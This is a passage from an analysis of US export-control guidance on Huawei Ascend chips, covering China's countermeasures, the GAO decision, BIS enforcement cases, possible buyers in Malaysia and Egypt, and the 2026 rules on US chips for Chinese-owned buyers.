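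No Chinese penalty or lawsuit over the Ascend guidance appears to have become public. A company that quietly bought other chips would leave little to prosecute. However, China has used the law in a dispute over shipping, when it took measures against five US-linked subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. It suspended those measures for a year in November 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Suspends anti-countermeasure measures against five related American subsidiaries of Hanwha Marine Corporation* (2025).

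### The investigation of September 2025

On 13 September 2025 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US measures on Chinese chips. The fourth item in its notice, *就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), refers to the "news and guidance" of May 2025 that restricted the use of advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and the use of US chips to train Chinese AI models. The other items are US tariffs since 2018, export controls since 2022 and restrictions under the CHIPS and Science Act, the US law that subsidises chipmaking.

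Under China's Foreign Trade Law, the government can respond to discriminatory trade restrictions with "corresponding measures". 蒋, 熊 and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the anti-discrimination investigation as the first of its kind into chips in *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (2025). The commerce ministry could use questionnaires, hearings and site visits, and it gave the US government 30 days to request consultations. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) reported that the ministry opened a separate anti-dumping case on American analog chips the same day, shortly before planned trade talks. Both cases gave China something to offer in negotiations.

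It is unclear whether China agreed to end its anti-discrimination investigation as part of its trade deal with the US. After Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, the White House announced in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), that China would end its investigations "targeting U.S. companies in the semiconductor supply chain", including antitrust and anti-dumping cases. Read literally, this promise does not cover the anti-discrimination investigation, which targets the US government.

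The investigation would normally have ended by mid-December 2025, but the ministry could extend it. The ministry appears not to have announced a finding or a formal termination. Global Trade Alert's *Anti-discrimination investigation into US measures against China* (2025) gives no revocation date, but the entry dates from the day the case opened, so the missing date is weak evidence that the case is still open. There is also no sign that the United States withdrew the guidance as part of the deal.

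Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026, and MOFCOM described the trade results as balanced and positive. Three weeks later, the ministry's spokesperson again protested against US chip controls, this time over a Commerce Department move to close "regulatory loopholes", Xinhua reported in *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor* (2026).

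## What legal force the guidance had, up to December 2026

The GP10 guidance did not ban anything new. GP10 already prohibited companies from knowingly using an illegally made chip, and the guidance mainly made it easier for BIS to prove that a company knew a chip was illegally made. China's commerce ministry nevertheless treated the guidance as a ban on Chinese chips.

### What BIS would have to prove

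To penalise someone for using an Ascend chip, BIS would have to establish four things:

1. The chip is subject to the EAR, because US software, technology or equipment played the necessary part in its design or production.
2. Someone broke the rules in connection with the chip, for instance by sending the design files to the factory without a required licence.
3. The user did something that GP10 forbids, such as buying, using, financing or servicing the chip.
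4. The user knew of the violation or was aware of a high probability of it.

The guidance helps BIS most with the fourth point. It also explains BIS's reasoning on the first two, but a general statement that a violation is "likely" does not prove anything about a particular chip, so BIS would still need evidence of who made the die and with which tools.

BIS might argue that it does not have to prove the second point, because awareness of a high probability of a violation counts as knowledge. Such a user would then be liable even if nobody could trace the chip's history. The user would answer that nobody can know of a violation that never happened. The user's argument seems to fit the wording of GP10 better.

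The third point covers more than owning or running a chip. Lichtenbaum notes that a related provision also forbids negotiations to facilitate any of the listed activities. A cloud company could therefore be at risk while still discussing an order with Huawei.

The user's best defence is proof that BIS licensed the chip's production, since there would then be no violation. Lichtenbaum expects that a company unable to show this may be found liable, which in practice shifts much of the burden of proof to the user. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) likewise describes a presumption that users can overcome in principle but will struggle to in practice.

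Other defences depend on the facts. The owner of an original Ascend 910 could rely on its date of manufacture. The owner of a slow 910B could point to its score, but footnote 1 would still cover the chip. A customer who rented computing power without learning which chips supplied it could deny knowledge. A company that already has the chips could ask BIS for a waiver to keep using them. Crowell & Moring point out that the usual licence exceptions for advanced chips do not apply to GP10.

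### How American lawyers read the guidance

Crowell & Moring wrote that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling, financing or servicing the three named chips and comparable Chinese ones. WilmerHale called it "nonregulatory guidance" that still gives exporters "knowledge". Lichtenbaum agrees that it does, and thinks the key question is now which activities count as dealing in a chip.

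WilmerHale's reading is closer to the law. Because the guidance is not itself a prohibition, BIS must show both that a company used a 910C and that someone broke the law in making the chip. Crowell & Moring's reading better describes how a cautious company will behave, since few companies would spend millions on servers in the hope of winning this argument later. WilmerHale overstates BIS's position once, when it says BIS warned that the chips "were improperly manufactured". BIS wrote only that a violation was likely.

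BIS officials have since taken a broader view than the published text. According to Lichtenbaum, they told industry groups that most activities connected with a Chinese 3A090 chip would raise a GP10 issue, and that server parts and software updates were only examples. The legal basis is weaker for parts than for software, since an update that helps the chip run arguably services it. Lichtenbaum asks BIS to publish its interpretation in an official document and explain the reasoning, because companies have to rely on what officials said in meetings.

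### Users outside the United States

BIS claims the same authority over a user in Kuala Lumpur as over one in California, but it would have more trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. Such a company may have more to fear from being put on the Entity List than from a fine.

BIS could put a company on the list without proving any of the four points above. In the AI training statement, it reserved the right to list foreign companies that had broken no US rule. Crowell & Moring comp
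are this to a "secondary sanction", a penalty that a government imposes on foreigners for business outside its jurisdiction. The statement's warning concerned training AI models for Chinese firms, but BIS could use the same power against a company that bought Ascend chips.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts 143 additions to the list in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. Users in China also had a reason to ignore the US warning, because their government had threatened legal action against anyone who complied.

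### The enforcement record

Miller & Chevalier describes a handful of BIS's enforcement cases up to June 2026. None concerns an Ascend chip, but two suggest what such a case might look like.

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, admitted 61 violations of the EAR, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and paid a combined $140 million. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. Cadence's legal team spotted the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to another organisation associated with that customer. BIS treated the later exports as a breach of GP10. The evidence of Cadence's knowledge came from inside the company, which makes it much stronger than a public notice that an Ascend buyer may not have read.

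In June 2026 BIS fined the German engineering company Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and automotive software made in Germany. BIS found that equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology or software were major components of the plants that produced them. Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates were the end users, so it needed US licences. BIS makes the same kind of argument about Ascend chips, and in the Bosch case it led to a penalty against a foreign manufacturer. But Bosch had reported itself and cooperated with the investigation, whereas SMIC is unlikely to tell BIS which American machines it used to make the 910C.

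Penalties can be much larger. In February 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports of its machines. This was twice the value of the transactions, the most the law allows. BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 financial year and has requested another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

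In November 2025, BIS's list of Chinese chips still named only the original three models, although Huawei promoted its newer 950 series in South Korea that year.

### The Government Accountability Office decision

On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruled on the May 2025 press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked whether the rescission it announced was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to reject it.

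GAO concluded that the Commerce Department's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it applied at once and to every company, and the department had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. GAO did not reach the same conclusion about the rescission. The department said it had only begun the process of rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and GAO agreed that this was not yet a final action.

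The Commerce Department argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO had accepted similar arguments before. In 2018, it found that a Justice Department order to prosecute illegal border crossings more strictly had shifted resources without changing anyone's legal obligations. In this case, however, the Commerce Department had set aside a whole group of licensing requirements. It had also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which GAO cited as evidence that the policy affected companies outside the government.

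The decision does not cover the Huawei warning. In a footnote, GAO says that the three guidance documents "are not incorporated into the Press Release itself" and that it mentions them only as background. The decision therefore leaves open whether the GP10 guidance is also a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress.

The decision may change little, even for the AI Diffusion Rule. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

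### Malaysia and Egypt

Foreign governments have also had to decide how seriously to take the Huawei warning. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to use Ascend chips, and the minister's office then retracted the remarks.

Huawei spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The guidance may have put buyers off, but Huawei was also short of chips. When it approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia in 2025, it offered only a couple of thousand processors, and they were its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs.

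By August 2026 Huawei was offering its best chips. It bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government within 12 months, using 1,408 chips from the 950 series for training. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would run the trained models. Stan estimates that all these chips together would match a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The order was small, but it would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

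BIS's guidance covers both chips, and the 910B is on its list. But the best-documented American response was commercial. The State Department tried to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before President Xi Jinping visited Cairo.

Xi and Egypt's president promised closer cooperation on AI but signed no agreement, according to Estado de Minas' *Egito pretende construir centro de dados de IA de US$ 1 bilhão* (2026). On 9 September, after Xi had left, Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology. Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) presents this as an American victory and notes that the Egyptian minister had met a US consortium of data-centre developers beforehand.

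However, the Nvidia project appears to be separate from the one Huawei bid for. Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Nvidia's main partner in Africa, Cassava Technologies, will develop the Nvidia project. Its planned capacity is 200 megawatts, but the first stage, which will take three years, will provide only 20. Egypt does not appear to have announced a winner for the tender Huawei entered, so Huawei may still get the contract.

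Malaysia returned to the question that September, when it was seriously evaluating Huawei's hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give it more control over national data, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip was the 910C, and state-linked Telekom Malaysia would manage the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Сизов (2026) reports in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei and that its government regarded the choice as purely commercial. Wang (2026) reports in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that, as of 8 September, Malaysia had not announced a supplier and the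 number of chips was unclear.

A Malaysian purchase would be the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese AI chips over American ones, and a good test of the guidance. Malaysia could hardly claim ignorance, since BIS had named the 910C and US officials had warned against buying it. But the United States would risk a serious diplomatic dispute if it punished a friendly government for buying Chinese chips. Telekom Malaysia would be easier to punish, especially if it depends on American suppliers for other equipment.

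### Binding rules on US-controlled chips

Before BIS did more in 2026 to restrict Chinese access to US-controlled chips, it had to clear up confusion that its announcement had caused. Since November 2023, advanced chips had needed a licence for any Chinese-owned recipient, even one outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different part of the EAR. When BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied.

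The confusion mattered because Chinese AI companies had subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether these subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips and other high-end processors without the necessary licences.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the original announcement. It said that the 2023 requirement still applied, and that its non-enforcement policy did not cover advanced chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The 2025 diversion guidance had already advised sellers to trace a customer's ownership, and the clarification made clear that a seller that finds a Chinese parent must get a licence.

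BIS was more lenient with data centres that already had the chips. Until further notice, the clarification did not require "bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of those chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". GP10 forbids the same four activities when someone knows of a violation, so BIS seems to have been reassuring data centres that they would not have to switch off chips that may have been sold illegally. It gave no similar assurance to data centres running Ascend chips.

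A Chinese company could still rent US-controlled chips from a foreign cloud provider that had no Chinese owner. The remote-access rule of November 2026 made this harder, because the licence requirement no longer depends on a link to weapons or military intelligence above a certain threshold of computing power. That threshold equals the computing power of 2,500 chips that only just reach the 3A090 score.

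| Buyer of US-controlled chips | BIS's advice in May 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company | Trace the customer's ownership | BIS has confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applies |
| Foreign cloud provider renting chips to Chinese companies | Ask about users; a licence may be needed for training linked to weapons or military intelligence | A licence is needed if the supplier knows that the computing power will exceed the threshold, except for commercial recommender systems |

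The November rule still depends on what the supplier knows, so the checks that BIS recommended in 2025 remain useful.

The AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when Miller & Chevalier reviewed it in mid-2026, although Crowell & Moring had written in May 2025 that BIS had "formally rescinded" it. BIS planned to complete the rescission by the end of September 2026. Until BIS removes or replaces the text, companies have to read the regulation alongside BIS's statements about which parts it enforces. The clarification of May 2026, for example, concerned the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies, which BIS was enforcing even though the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten that section.
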